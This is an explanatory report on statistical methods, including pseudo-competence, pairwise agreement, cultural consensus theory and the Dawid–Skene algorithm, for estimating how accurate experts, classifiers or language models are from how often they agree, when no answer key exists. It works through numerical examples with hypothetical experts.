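# Estimating how competent experts are from how often they agree with each other

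## What is being estimated, and why look at agreement?

A family of statistical methods estimates how reliable experts are from how often they agree with each other, for cases where nobody can check their answers. The methods need only a table of who answered what. An expert who often gives the same answers as the others gets a higher estimate than one who rarely does.

Suppose a foundation asks five forecasters forty yes-or-no questions about events ten years away, but has to commit its money this year. The forecasters split on half the questions, so it matters which of them to believe, and the foundation can't wait for the outcomes to find out. A hospital has a similar problem if its radiologists read mammograms and nobody follows up the women they send home, because neither the radiologist nor the hospital learns of a missed tumour.

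An expert, here, is any source of opinions on a set of questions, such as a person, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) or a language model. An expert can be less accurate than a coin flip. The pool is the set of experts who answer the same questions and whom the decision maker compares. The ground truth is the correct answer to a question, which the decision maker does not have. Competence, written p, is the probability that an expert answers a question correctly. Sevüktekin and Singer (2023), in *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation*, define it as p = P(X = Y), where X is the expert's opinion and Y is the ground truth, and they treat p as the same for every question in the set. With an answer key, the decision maker could estimate p by counting correct answers, so 28 right out of 40 would give 0.7. The methods in this report try to learn about p without the key.

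Describing each expert's competence with a single number is a simplification. A radiologist who catches 90% of cancers and correctly clears 70% of healthy women is right on 80% of cases if half the women have cancer, but on 72% if one in ten does, though her skill has not changed.

### Missing track records and their substitutes

Where a track record exists, it is the best guide to competence. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, ranked thousands of volunteers on accuracy after a season of about nine months and more than a hundred questions, and called the top 2% "superforecasters". Skill of this kind is real and fairly stable. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) split each forecaster's questions at random into two halves and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on one half and accuracy on the other (0 means no linear relation, 1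 a perfect one).

But the procedure works only for questions that resolve within months, and only if the organiser can wait. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the answers are often too expensive to obtain or come only after the decision. Their examples are investment firms with several analysts, tumour boards and panels that review grant applications. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) note in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* that ethical or legal limits can also make existing records unavailable. Their mammogram data show how long an answer can take, since a woman counted as healthy only after two years without cancer.

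So people fall back on seniority, reputation and confidence. The evidence for these is poor, at least in forecasting. Among 515 forecasters whom Atanasov and Himmelstein analysed, forecasting error had a correlation of 0.01 with holding an advanced degree and 0.00 with forecasters' ratings of their own expertise. In earlier work they review, physicians who had worked on a clinical trial predicted its results no better than outside observers did, and the political experts most in demand with the media and policy makers tended to be more overconfident. Intelligence tests did better, with a correlation of about 0.27 between higher scores and smaller errors, but they are still much weaker evidence than a track record. Most of these figures come from tournaments on geopolitics and economics, and seniority may count for more in fields where people get quick, accurate feedback.

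Confidence does carry information. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired participants who had no contact with each other and, on each trial, took the answer of whichever one was more confident. The pairs generally did better than single participants. On questions that most participants got wrong, however, this method did worse than the better individual alone. Koriat argues that confidence follows how widely an answer is shared, not whether it is right. If so, confidence is an indirect measure of agreement, and it too misleads when most people are wrong.

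### From the crowd to its members

The case for using agreement starts from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved in 1785. The theorem applies to a group that chooses between two possible answers by majority vote. If each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others, then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

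Three experts who are each right 70% of the time are enough to show the effect. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although each member is still right only 70% of the time. With five such experts the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven it is right 92.2% of the time. The same thing happens when tossing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, because the chance of getting more tails than heads shrinks as the number of tosses grows.

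The theorem depends on both assumptions. If the three experts all copy one source, their majority is right 70% of the time, and adding a hundred more copies changes nothing. If they are independent but each is right only 30% of the time, their majority is right 21.6% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. For this reason, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) describe the theorem as resting on a knife's edge in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, a study of peer review.

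Condorcet gave every voter the same competence, so in his setting there is nobody to rank. If competences differ, we can use the majority's answers to judge each expert's. When the majority is usually right, an expert who agrees with it is probably right too. For example, a fourth expert who is right 60% of the time agrees with the majority of the three above when both she and they are right (0.6 × 0.784) or both are wrong (0.4 × 0.216), which comes to about 56% of questions. Her chance of being right is 84% on the questions where she agrees and 29% on those where she disagrees, and we can tell which questions are which without the answer key.

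Over many questions, this gives information about the expert herself. A colleague who is right 90% of the time would agree with the same majority on about 73% of questions, compared with her 56%. These agreement rates rank the two experts correctly, though neither rate equals the expert's competence. The ranking is correct for any two experts compared with the same majority, as long as that majority is right more than half the time.

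The answers alone cannot establish the condition on the majority. Reversing the answer key for a table of yes-or-no answers means that an expert who was right 80% of the time is now right 20% of the time, but it leaves every rate of agreement unchanged. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) contains a similar theorem about AI agents that all judge the material through one shared representation of it. If their decision depends only on that representation, the decision's accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 1 while the pattern of their outputs stays the same. The premise that the pool is more often right than wrong therefore has to come from outside the answers. Kurvers and colleagues think this premise is reasonable for many yes-or-no problems, perhaps most, and it requires less information than a track record for each member.

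### Conditional independence

Independence has to be defined more carefully than Condorcet's version suggests. Two neighbours asked whether it rained last night will usually give the same answer, because both answers depend on the same weather. Suppose it did rain, but the first neighbour says it did not. If she slept through it, her mistake is no reason to doubt the second neighbour, but it is a very good reason if both of them judged by looking at the same covered patio.

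The sleeping neighbour illustrates conditional independence, the assumption that, once the correct answer is fixed, one expert's mistake tells nothing about another's. In symbols, for experts i and j and any possible answers a and b:

P(Xᵢ = a, Xⱼ = b | Y) = P(Xᵢ = a | Y) × P(Xⱼ = b | Y)

Sevüktekin and Singer stress that independent mistakes do not make the opinions themselves independent. Two experts who are each right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of yes-or-no questions, while two people flipping coins agree on 50%. The experts agree eight percentage points more often because both their opinions depend on the same correct answer, and the estimation methods rely on that difference.

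Parisi and colleagues suggest that the assumption may nearly hold for advisers who have not communicated, or for algorithms with different designs or separate sources of data. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists influences that can push people towards the same mistake even if they never meet, such as shared evidence, a shared method or the heat of the room. For example, two radiologists trained on the same textbook can miss the same unusual tumour.

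A natural repair is to hold more than the correct answer fixed. Jurors' remaining mistakes may well be independent given the defendant's guilt, the testimony and everything else the jurors have in common. But some of the situations held fixed will then include a witness who lies convincingly, and in those the typical juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Holding more shared circumstances fixed therefore makes independence more plausible but makes it harder to believe the other assumption, that experts do better than a coin flip in every case. The entry calls this a fundamental tension between the two premises, and agreement data cannot resolve it. In practice, most methods hold only the correct answer fixed and rely on shared influences being mild.

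### What competences are good for

A decision maker can use a ranking to choose one adviser. Combining all the opinions takes more than a ranking, because the best way to weight the votes depends on the actual values of p.

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and that mistakes are conditionally independent. If an expert with competence p says yes, the odds in favour of yes go up by a factor of p/(1 − p). For p = 0.9 the factor is 9, and for p = 0.6 it is 1.5. Factors from independent experts multiply, so their logarithms add, and the most accurate rule gives each vote the weight

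w = log(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with the larger total. This is the log-odds weight. It is zero for an expert who does no better than a coin and negative for one who does worse, whose vote then counts for the opposite answer.

Abramowitz and colleagues give an example with five experts whose competences are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Their weights are about 0.41 for each of the first three, 0.85 for the fourth and 2.2 for the last. The best expert outweighs the other four together. If she votes yes and they all vote no, her vote multiplies the odds of yes by 9, while theirs together multiply the odds of no by roughly 7.9. The optimal rule is therefore to follow her vote, which is right 90% of the time, whereas a simple majority of the five is right 82% of the time.

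In practice the experts' competences are unknown, but the same example suggests that rough estimates are often good enough. Suppose a judge who is right only 60% of the time rates each expert by how often that expert would agree with him. His weights are all far too small, but their proportions are about right, and the weighted vote is correct 89.8% of the time. This assumes he knows the agreement rates exactly, which would take a great many questions.

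### Where the idea came from

The idea arose separately in several fields, and one of the earliest formal versions comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, set out to estimate how often observers make errors in patient records when the patient's true response is unavailable. In anthropology, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, start from an ethnographer doing fieldwork who knows neither the answers to the interview questions nor how much each informant knows. Their model estimates both together. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the answers of the people who know most.

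In machine learning, Parisi and colleagues credit Dawid and Skene and offer a quicker way to rank classifiers. In research on voting, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, cite earlier authors who used each expert's rate of agreement with the majority as a proxy for competence. Kurvers and colleagues applied a very simple version to human judgement, and acknowledge its similarity to the anthropologists' model. Researchers who study forecasting tournaments score people by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that these scores predicted accuracy better than the other measures they tested that need no outcomes. The newest work treats language models as the experts. In October 2026, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, inferred the reliability of nine small models from their answers alone. On a benchmark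 of 1,560 questions, the resulting weights did about as well as weights fitted with the answer key.

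## How does agreement rank experts by accuracy?

The fourth expert in the jury example was not part of the majority that judged her. Most pools have no such outsider, so members can only be compared with each other, and nobody knows beforehand which of them are accurate. Two measures of agreement can be used in this situation. Average pairwise agreement is the share of questions on which an expert gives the same answer as another expert, averaged over all the others. Pseudo-competence is the probability that an expert agrees with the majority vote of all the others. Both measures build on a simple calculation for two experts.

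### How often two experts agree

Suppose Ana is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and Dev on 60%, and their mistakes are conditionally independent. Suppose too that each of them does equally well whether the correct answer is yes or no. As with the two experts in the previous section, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which here comes to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of questions. For any experts i and j,

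P(i and j agree) = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

Two experts with a competence of 0.9 agree on 82% of questions, while two with a competence of 0.6 agree on 52%, barely more than the 50% expected from two people flipping coins. Accurate experts agree with each other more often than inaccurate experts agree with anyone. Kurvers and colleagues saw this pattern in their data on doctors, forecasters and quiz takers.

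They begin their argument with a single benchmark person, who answers the same questions as everyone else and is right with probability b. If we put her into the formula and subtract expert i's agreement with her from expert j's, we get

(pⱼ − pᵢ) × (2b − 1)

The difference between two experts' rates of agreement with the benchmark expert equals the difference in their accuracy multiplied by a factor that depends only on her accuracy. If she is right 90% of the time, the factor is 0.8, and an expert who is ten percentage points more accurate than another agrees with her eight points more often. If she is right 55% of the time, the same expert agrees with her only one point more often. If she is right only 40% of the time, the factor is negative, and the less accurate expert agrees with her more often.

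A committee can take the place of the benchmark person, with b as the chance that its majority is right. Sevüktekin and Singer (2021), in *Blind Exploration and Exploitation of Stochastic Experts*, compare this with measuring lines against another line of unknown length, which shows which line is longest but not how long any of them is. The comparison doesn't cover a benchmark that is usually wrong, which reverses the ranking as a measuring line could only do if its length were negative.

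### Comparing everyone with everyone

Without an answer key, a decision maker cannot tell whether the person chosen as a benchmark is more accurate than a coin flip. Kurvers and colleagues therefore measure how often each expert agrees with each of the others and take the average. An unreliable colleague has a limited effect on that average because she supplies only one of several comparisons.

Take a pool of N experts and pick two of them, i and j. Expert i's average contains her agreement with j, and j's average contains his agreement with i. These are the same number, so they cancel when we subtract one average from the other. What remains is a comparison with the N − 2 people whom i and j have in common, and each of them acts as a benchmark in the sense above. Adding up their contributions and dividing by the N − 1 comparisons that went into each average gives

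expected gap between j and i = (pⱼ − pᵢ) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2m − 1)

where m is the mean competence of the N − 2 others. The fraction is close to 1 except in very small pools. The last factor matters more, since it decides both how much of the true difference survives and whether it points the right way. If m is above one half, the more accurate expert has the higher expected agreement.

To guarantee the whole ranking, this has to hold for every pair. The exact condition is that the mean competence of the remaining experts is above one half whichever two we remove. This is slightly stronger than requiring the whole pool to be right more often than wrong on average, and the difference can matter in a small pool, as an example below shows.

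Kurvers and colleagues illustrate the result with ten experts whose competences run from 0.55 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05. The infallible expert agrees with the others on 75% of questions on average, and the weakest on 53%. Ranking the experts by average agreement puts them in the correct order of competence, but their agreement rates span only 22 percentage points, compared with 45 for their competences.

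### Comparing each expert with the others' majority

Using the majority as a stand-in for the truth is an older idea. In *Beyond Condorcet*, Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011) credit Grofman and Feld with proposing in 1983 to estimate a voter's skill from how often the voter had sided with the majority. That majority includes the voter's own vote, which Sevüktekin and Singer leave out because it always agrees with itself.

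Counting an expert's own vote in the majority she is compared with inflates her agreement rate, even if she knows nothing. If three people flip coins, each agrees with the majority 75% of the time, because she is in the minority only when the other two both get the opposite result. With 101 coin-flippers, the figure is still 54%. Excluding her own vote makes it 50% in both cases, as it should be.

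If every member does better than chance and answers every question, this bonus does not change the expected order within a pool. But it distorts comparisons between people from panels of different sizes. Someone who flips coins on a panel with two experts of competence 0.9 and 0.8 agrees with the panel's majority 63% of the time. She would look better than someone who is right 60% of the time on a panel of a hundred whose majority is almost never wrong. The bonus also raises a guesser's expected agreement above one half, so one half no longer works as a threshold for spotting members who do worse than chance.

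With the expert's own vote excluded, write c for the chance that the majority of the others is right. Ties, which can occur when the number of others is even, go to a coin flip. The expert agrees with that majority when both are right or both are wrong, so

pseudo-competence of i = pᵢc + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − c)

This is the two-person formula with the majority in place of the second person. Replacing c with the mean competence of the other experts gives the average pairwise agreement, as if the expert were compared with a randomly chosen colleague on each question instead of with the majority. To estimate pseudo-competence from a table of answers, the decision maker removes one expert's column, finds the majority answer in the remaining columns for each question, and counts how often the expert matches it.

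Let Ben (0.8) and Chloe (0.7) join Ana (0.9) and Dev (0.6). Ana's yardstick is the majority of Ben, Chloe and Dev. It is right if all three are (0.336) or if exactly two are (0.452), which makes c = 0.788. Her pseudo-competence is 0.9 × 0.788 + 0.1 × 0.212 = 0.730. Her average pairwise agreement is the mean of her agreement with Ben (0.74), with Chloe (0.66) and with Dev (0.58), or 0.660. The same steps for everyone give:

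| Expert | Competence | Chance that the others' majority is right | Pseudo-competence | Average pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.788 | 0.730 | 0.660 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.834 | 0.700 | 0.640 |
| Chloe | 0.7 | 0.876 | 0.650 | 0.607 |
| Dev | 0.6 | 0.902 | 0.580 | 0.560 |

Both measures rank the four experts in the right order. Ana and Dev differ by 30 points in competence, but only by 15 in pseudo-competence and 10 in average pairwise agreement.

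In a pool of four, pairwise agreement and pseudo-competence always rank the experts in the same order, however small the sample, because Ana gains on Ben by either measure only on questions where the two differ and both Chloe and Dev side with her. In larger pools the rankings can differ, because pairwise agreement depends on whether the others split six to five or eleven to nothing, while pseudo-competence depends only on which side has the majority. Kurvers and colleagues derive qualitatively the same predictions for both kinds of measure (their majority measure counts how often a person's decision matches the majority's), and the two were closely correlated in all four of their datasets.

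### Why different yardsticks still give the right order

As the table shows, pseudo-competence measures each expert against a different majority, and the weaker the expert, the more accurate that majority is. Dev's majority is right on 90.2% of questions because it includes Ana, while Ana's is right on only 78.8% because it doesn't. The argument about a common benchmark therefore doesn't apply, and one might worry that a weak expert could score higher than a strong one because her majority is more accurate.

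To see when this can happen, we can split the questions into those where Ana and Ben give the same answer and those where they differ. When they give the same answer, each is compared with Chloe, Dev and one vote that matches their own. Either both match the majority of those three votes or neither does, so these questions don't affect which of them matches the majority more often.

If they differ, one of them is right. Ana is right and Ben wrong on 18% of questions, and the reverse is true on 8%. The difference between these figures is the difference in their competences, ten points. Whoever is right on such a question faces the other's wrong vote and needs Chloe and Dev to outweigh it. Whoever is wrong faces a right vote and needs Chloe and Dev to outweigh that. The gap in pseudo-competence is then

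(pᵢ − pⱼ) × (R − W)

where R is the chance that the rest of the pool, joined by one wrong vote, still reaches the right answer, and W is the chance that the rest, joined by one right vote, still reaches the wrong one. For Ana and Ben, R is the chance that Chloe and Dev are both right, 0.42, and W is the chance that both are wrong, 0.12. The gap is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, as in the table.

Sevüktekin and Singer use this expression to prove that pseudo-competence ranks experts correctly in any finite pool of three or more whose members are each right more than half the time. If every member were guessing, R and W would be equal. Raising any member's competence can only raise R and lower W, so R is larger than W for every pair when all members do better than guessing. In such a pool, each expert's pseudo-competence is also lower than her true competence but still above one half.

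Pools that contain some people who do worse than chance are harder. Here the two authors assume that the pool is "consistent", meaning the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as more members join. They show that the order is right again once the pool is large enough, and that the estimates are "pessimistic" about everyone's usefulness. Pseudo-competence understates the good experts and overstates the bad ones, so both end up too close to one half, though on the correct side of it. The order is right because removing any two people from a large enough consistent pool leaves a group that is more likely to outvote a wrong answer than a right one, which makes R larger than W again.

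The theorem does not give the pool size at which this begins, and the ranking can be wrong in small mixed pools. Suppose Ed, who is right on 20% of questions, replaces Dev. The pool's mean competence is still 0.65, and for each of the four members, the majority of the other three is right more than half the time (63.6% for Ana, and more for everyone else). Yet Ben now ranks above Ana, who is more competent, on both pseudo-competence (0.619 to 0.609) and average pairwise agreement (0.560 to 0.553). Their order depends on how often each agrees with Chloe and Ed, whose mean competence is 0.45.

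Sevüktekin and Singer remark in passing that a reliable majority of peers for each expert is enough to preserve the order, but this example shows that it isn't. Such a majority guarantees only that good experts score above one half and bad ones below. To preserve the order, the pool must pass a stricter test, R > W, on every pair, which Sevüktekin and Singer derive in their appendix. In a pool of four, this test is equivalent to the condition of Kurvers and colleagues. Here, Ed's pseudo-competence of 0.26 identifies him as a bad expert, so the decision maker can drop him and rank the remaining three again, which puts Ana back in first place.

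### Why the best experts lose the most

Pseudo-competence differs from competence only because the others' majority makes mistakes, which happens on a share 1 − c of the questions. When the majority is wrong and the expert is right, she loses credit she has earned. When both are wrong, she gets credit she hasn't earned. The net loss is

pᵢ − pseudo-competence of i = (2pᵢ − 1) × (1 − c)

An expert of competence 0.5 loses nothing, because the two kinds of error cancel. Ana's score falls 17 points short of her competence, because she is right against a mistaken majority on 19.1% of questions and shares its mistake on only 2.1%. Ben's score falls 10 points short, Chloe's 5 and Dev's 2. Ana loses the most because she has the most correct answers to lose credit for, and because her majority is the least accurate of the four, since she is missing from it.

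The same formula holds for average pairwise agreement if c is again the mean competence of the others. The loss is usually larger for pairwise agreement, because the majority in a reasonably competent pool is more accurate than a typical member. The difference grows with the size of the pool. If everyone has a competence of 0.7, average pairwise agreement is 58% whatever the pool's size, while pseudo-competence is 61% in a pool of four, 66% in a pool of ten and just under 70% in a pool of fifty.

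This makes pseudo-competence the better choice for reading the scores as rough accuracies, at least in a large pool with independent mistakes. Methods that undo the shrinkage to recover accuracies need more information than either average provides. If the agreement rates were known exactly, a uniform shrinkage would not change the ranking. In practice, the decision maker estimates them from a limited number of questions, and chance can easily hide small gaps between experts.

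For a 95% chance of ranking Ana above Ben, we need about 70 questions if we score them with the answer key and about 420 if we rank them by agreement. Ana and Dev are much easier to tell apart, needing about 10 questions with the answer key and 30 by agreement. The foundation in the opening example has forty questions, so in a pool like this one, agreement would be fairly good at separating the strongest forecaster from the weakest but poor at separating the top two.

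Baharad and colleagues give an example in which the shrinkage is severe. Five voters with competences of 0.46, 0.54, 0.92, 0.20 and 0.92 vote on ten issues. In the simulated votes, one of the two best voters is right on all ten issues, but the majority is right on only six. She therefore agrees with the majority on only six issues and ranks fourth of the five, behind a voter with a competence of 0.46. Leaving her own vote out of the majority doesn't improve her rank, and ranking voters by average pairwise agreement also puts her fourth.

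The gap formula explains this. The other three voters have a mean competence of about 0.53, so the 38-point difference in competence between her and the voter at 0.54 shrinks to an expected difference of 1.5 points in average pairwise agreement, which is too small to detect with ten questions.

Baharad and colleagues also object that Grofman and Feld's method can be inconsistent. It estimates the voters' skills by treating the simple majority as correct. But if we then weight the votes by those skills, the weighted vote may go the other way on some issues, and those new outcomes would imply different skills. This criticism is fair, but it bears more on how accurate the estimates are than on whether they put the voters in the right order when the pool is competent.

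The small gaps do little harm when there are many questions. Sevüktekin and Singer (2021) simulated 100 experts with competences between 0.5 and 0.75 answering a total of 100,000 questions. Their program consulted only a few experts on each question, scored each expert by whether she agreed with the majority of the others consulted, and gradually shifted to those with better scores. With eight consultations per question, two of the selection rules settled on experts whose accuracy was within 0.5% of the best available. However, the simulated experts satisfied all the assumptions, and few decision makers have 100,000 questions to ask.

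### What the answers alone cannot settle

Agreement cannot rank a pool of two experts. Ana agrees with Ben as often as Ben agrees with Ana, so every measure of agreement gives them the same score, and the factor (N − 2)/(N − 1) in the gap formula is zero. If they agree on 66% of questions, one may be right 90% of the time and the other 70%, or one may always be right and the other right 66% of the time. In either case, we cannot tell from their answers which expert is better.

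Estimating each person's accuracy from agreement requires at least three people who are not just guessing, and adding guessers does not help. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, study workers who label data online for small payments. They define a worker's reliability as 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a correct answer, so reliability is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. If only two workers have a reliability other than zero, the whole crowd's answers reveal only the product of those two reliabilities. A third such worker makes it possible to estimate them separately, because she can act as a benchmark for the other two.

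The other limit is more troublesome because adding experts or questions doesn't remove it. As the previous section noted, reversing the answer key leaves every rate of agreement unchanged. Replacing each p with 1 − p swaps the probability that two experts are both right with the probability that they are both wrong, so the sum of the two, which is their rate of agreement, stays the same. A pool with competences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would therefore produce exactly the same last two columns in the table above. Ana would still have the highest agreement, but she would be the least accurate of the four.

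More elaborate statistics cannot solve this problem. Baharad and colleagues point out that if yes and no are equally likely beforehand, swapping every expert's chances of being right and wrong leaves the observed votes exactly as probable. Their own method, which searches for the competences that make the votes most probable, sometimes returns the swapped set. In their simulations this caused most of the method's errors, and whenever it happened the method got every issue wrong.

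The only missing information is which of two mirror-image solutions is correct, and authors use different assumptions to decide. Parisi and colleagues, who rank classifiers by a related calculation that leaves the same ambiguity, suggest assuming that most of the classifiers are better than random. Bonald and Combes require the average reliability to be positive, and prove that this and three informed workers are enough to determine everyone's reliability in principle. Baharad and colleagues assume only that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong.

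The last assumption is very weak. A pool with one expert of competence 0.99 and five of competence 0.3 satisfies it, although its members are right only 41.5% of the time on average. But when a unanimous vote is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a small error in the estimates can lead to the wrong choice between the mirror images, as happened with the method of Baharad and colleagues.

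The pool with Ed in it meets all three of these assumptions, so with enough questions, its members' answers contain the information needed to rank Ana above Ben. Average agreement fails to extract this information because it gives Ed's agreement with Ana and Ben the same weight as Chloe's. Ranking by raw agreement therefore requires stronger assumptions about the pool than choosing between the mirror images does.

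One known answer can help a lot with that choice. In the original pool of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, all four are right on 30.2% of questions and all four are wrong on 0.24%. Suppose the decision maker looks up the answer to one question on which they were unanimous and finds that they were right. That outcome is 126 times as probable if their competences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 as if they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A hospital that can follow up even a few patients, or a foundation that can wait for one or two early outcomes, can therefore test the premise instead of assuming it, as long as those cases are typical of the rest.

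## Can agreement show how accurate each expert is, and not only who is better?

Average agreement understates the accuracy of good experts because the colleagues they are compared with make mistakes. Averaging also discards the agreement rates of individual pairs. With three or more experts, a decision maker can use those rates to correct for the colleagues' mistakes and estimate each expert's competence.

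### Three experts, three equations

Write aᵢⱼ for the share of questions on which experts i and j agree. If their mistakes are conditionally independent, and each does equally well whether the correct answer is yes or no, some algebra turns the earlier formula for two experts into

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

Each bracket on the right is one expert's reliability, as Bonald and Combes define it. One agreement rate gives only the product of two reliabilities, but three experts form three pairs, which give three equations in three unknowns.

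Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ana and Chloe on 66%, and Ben and Chloe on 62%. Doubling these rates and subtracting 1 gives the products 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If we multiply the two products that involve Ana and divide by the one that doesn't, Ben's and Chloe's reliabilities cancel and leave the square of Ana's:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Ana's reliability is therefore 0.8. Ben's is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and Chloe's is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. Adding 1 to each reliability and halving the result gives competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the same values that produced the agreement rates.

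Taking −0.8 as the square root of 0.64 instead gives competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the mirror image from the previous section. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derives the same solution for classifiers and rules out the mirror image by requiring every classifier to do better than chance.

The answer is exact only if we know the agreement rates exactly. Suppose the three experts answer 40 questions, and Ana and Ben agree on 30, Ana and Chloe on 26, and Ben and Chloe on 22. Each count is within three of what we would expect if their competences were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, yet the formula gives Ana an accuracy of 111%. This happens because the formula divides by Ben and Chloe's product, which is 0.10 instead of 0.24 because they agreed slightly less often than expected.

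Estimating Ana's competence to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 950 questions in a pool of three experts, compared with about 140 with an answer key. A larger pool narrows the gap because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of experts. Ten experts form 45 pairs, whose agreement rates give 45 equations for ten unknown competences, so chance errors in the rates partly cancel.

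### Cultural consensus theory

Romney and colleagues built their theory of informants' knowledge on the same calculation, and extended it to questions with more than two possible answers. In their model, an informant knows the answer to a question with probability D. Otherwise she guesses, and each of the L options is equally likely. Her chance of being right is

D + (1 − D)/L

Someone who knows 70% of the answers to a five-option test should therefore get 76% right. Romney and colleagues call D "competence", but it leaves out lucky guesses, so it is smaller than p. For yes-or-no questions, D equals 2p − 1, the reliability used above.

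Two informants give the same answer if both know it, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both guess and happen to choose the same option. The three probabilities add up to

aᵢⱼ = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

and solving for the product gives

DᵢDⱼ = (L × aᵢⱼ − 1)/(L − 1)

This is the correction for guessing, which reduces to 2aᵢⱼ − 1 when there are two options. Ana and Ben, with D of 0.8 and 0.6, agree on 74% of yes-or-no questions but would agree on only 61% of questions with four options, because lucky matches are rarer. The correction gives 0.48 in both cases.

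More options make each question more informative for the same reason. When Romney and colleagues repeated one of their tests with fill-in-the-blank questions, each question added about as much retest reliability as five true-or-false questions. The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer spread their guesses evenly. If one wrong option is especially tempting, people will match on it more often than the formula allows for, and the formula will count those extra matches as knowledge.

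With more than three informants, there are more equations than unknowns, and no set of D values satisfies all of them in real data. Romney and colleagues put the corrected agreement rates in a square table, with a row and a column for each person, and look for the D values whose pairwise products come closest to the entries. They ignore the diagonal, which pairs each person with herself. This is a form of factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few hidden traits. Here the only hidden trait is knowledge of the answer key.

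In one test of the method, 41 students answered forty true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' real scores. On average, they put students at 77% correct, slightly above the true figure of about 75%. In two multiple-choice exams, with 60 and 35 students, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

They also repeated the analysis with only four of the 41 students, two strong and two weak. The table below converts their estimates into percentages of correct answers and adds the three-expert formula's results for the first three students.

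| Student | Three-expert formula | Estimate from four students | Estimate from all 41 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68% | 68% | 67% | 68% |
| Second | 99% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Third | 85% | 88% | 87% | 90% |
| Fourth | – | 56% | 59% | 63% |

The three-expert formula estimates that the second student is almost infallible. Adding one weak student improves this estimate, and adding 37 more brings it within a point of her score. When Romney and colleagues weighted the votes by these estimates, four students' votes gave 37 of the 40 correct answers, and all 41 students' votes gave 39. The remaining question was about the star of the film *Spartacus*, whose name most of the students got wrong.

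The same table of agreement rates can be used to check whether everyone is answering from one shared key. If they are, a single factor should explain most of the pattern, and every informant should have a positive D. In the student test, the first factor was five times as large as the second. When 24 informants in Guatemala sorted 27 diseases as contagious or not, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. But when 23 informants sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 informants had a negative D. Romney and colleagues concluded that these informants had no common set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, so there was no knowledge for the model to measure.

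A pool of experts can pass this check and still be wrong, because a false belief that everyone shares also produces a single factor. This may not matter to an anthropologist who wants to describe the shared belief, but a hospital that wants to know which diseases are actually contagious still needs a reason to think the informants' shared answers are true.

Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, measured how much precision is lost when the answers are unknown. They simulated ten informants who answered fifty yes-or-no questions, with true competences between 75% and 95%. Averaged over many runs, the estimates were within one percentage point of the true values. For an informant who was right 75% of the time, individual estimates typically missed by six or seven points, compared with six if the answers were known. The responses of ten fairly competent people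 can therefore replace nearly all of the information in the answer key, if their mistakes are independent and the questions are equally hard. Romney and colleagues report that in their simulations even fairly large differences in difficulty made the estimates only slightly worse.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Pairwise agreement rates leave out some of the information in the table of answers, such as how often three particular experts all agree. Dawid and Skene use the whole table to find the error rates that make the observed answers most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimates. This is difficult because we start with neither the correct answers, from which we could easily work out each expert's error rates, nor the error rates, from which we could work out the most probable answers.

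Their solution is to guess one and then improve each in turn:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each expert's error rates as if those answers were correct.
3. Use the error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer to each question is.
4. Return to step 2, now counting each answer in proportion to its probability, and continue until the estimates stop changing.

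This is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general procedure for problems with missing data.

In this example, Ana, Ben and Chloe answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and their votes split exactly as we would expect from competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that yes and no are equally likely to be correct and that each expert has a single error rate.

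| Votes | Questions | Chance that the majority is right, after one round |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51 | 99.4% |
| Ana disagrees with the others | 11 | 70.1% |
| Ben disagrees with the others | 15 | 82.7% |
| Chloe disagrees with the others | 23 | 93.2% |

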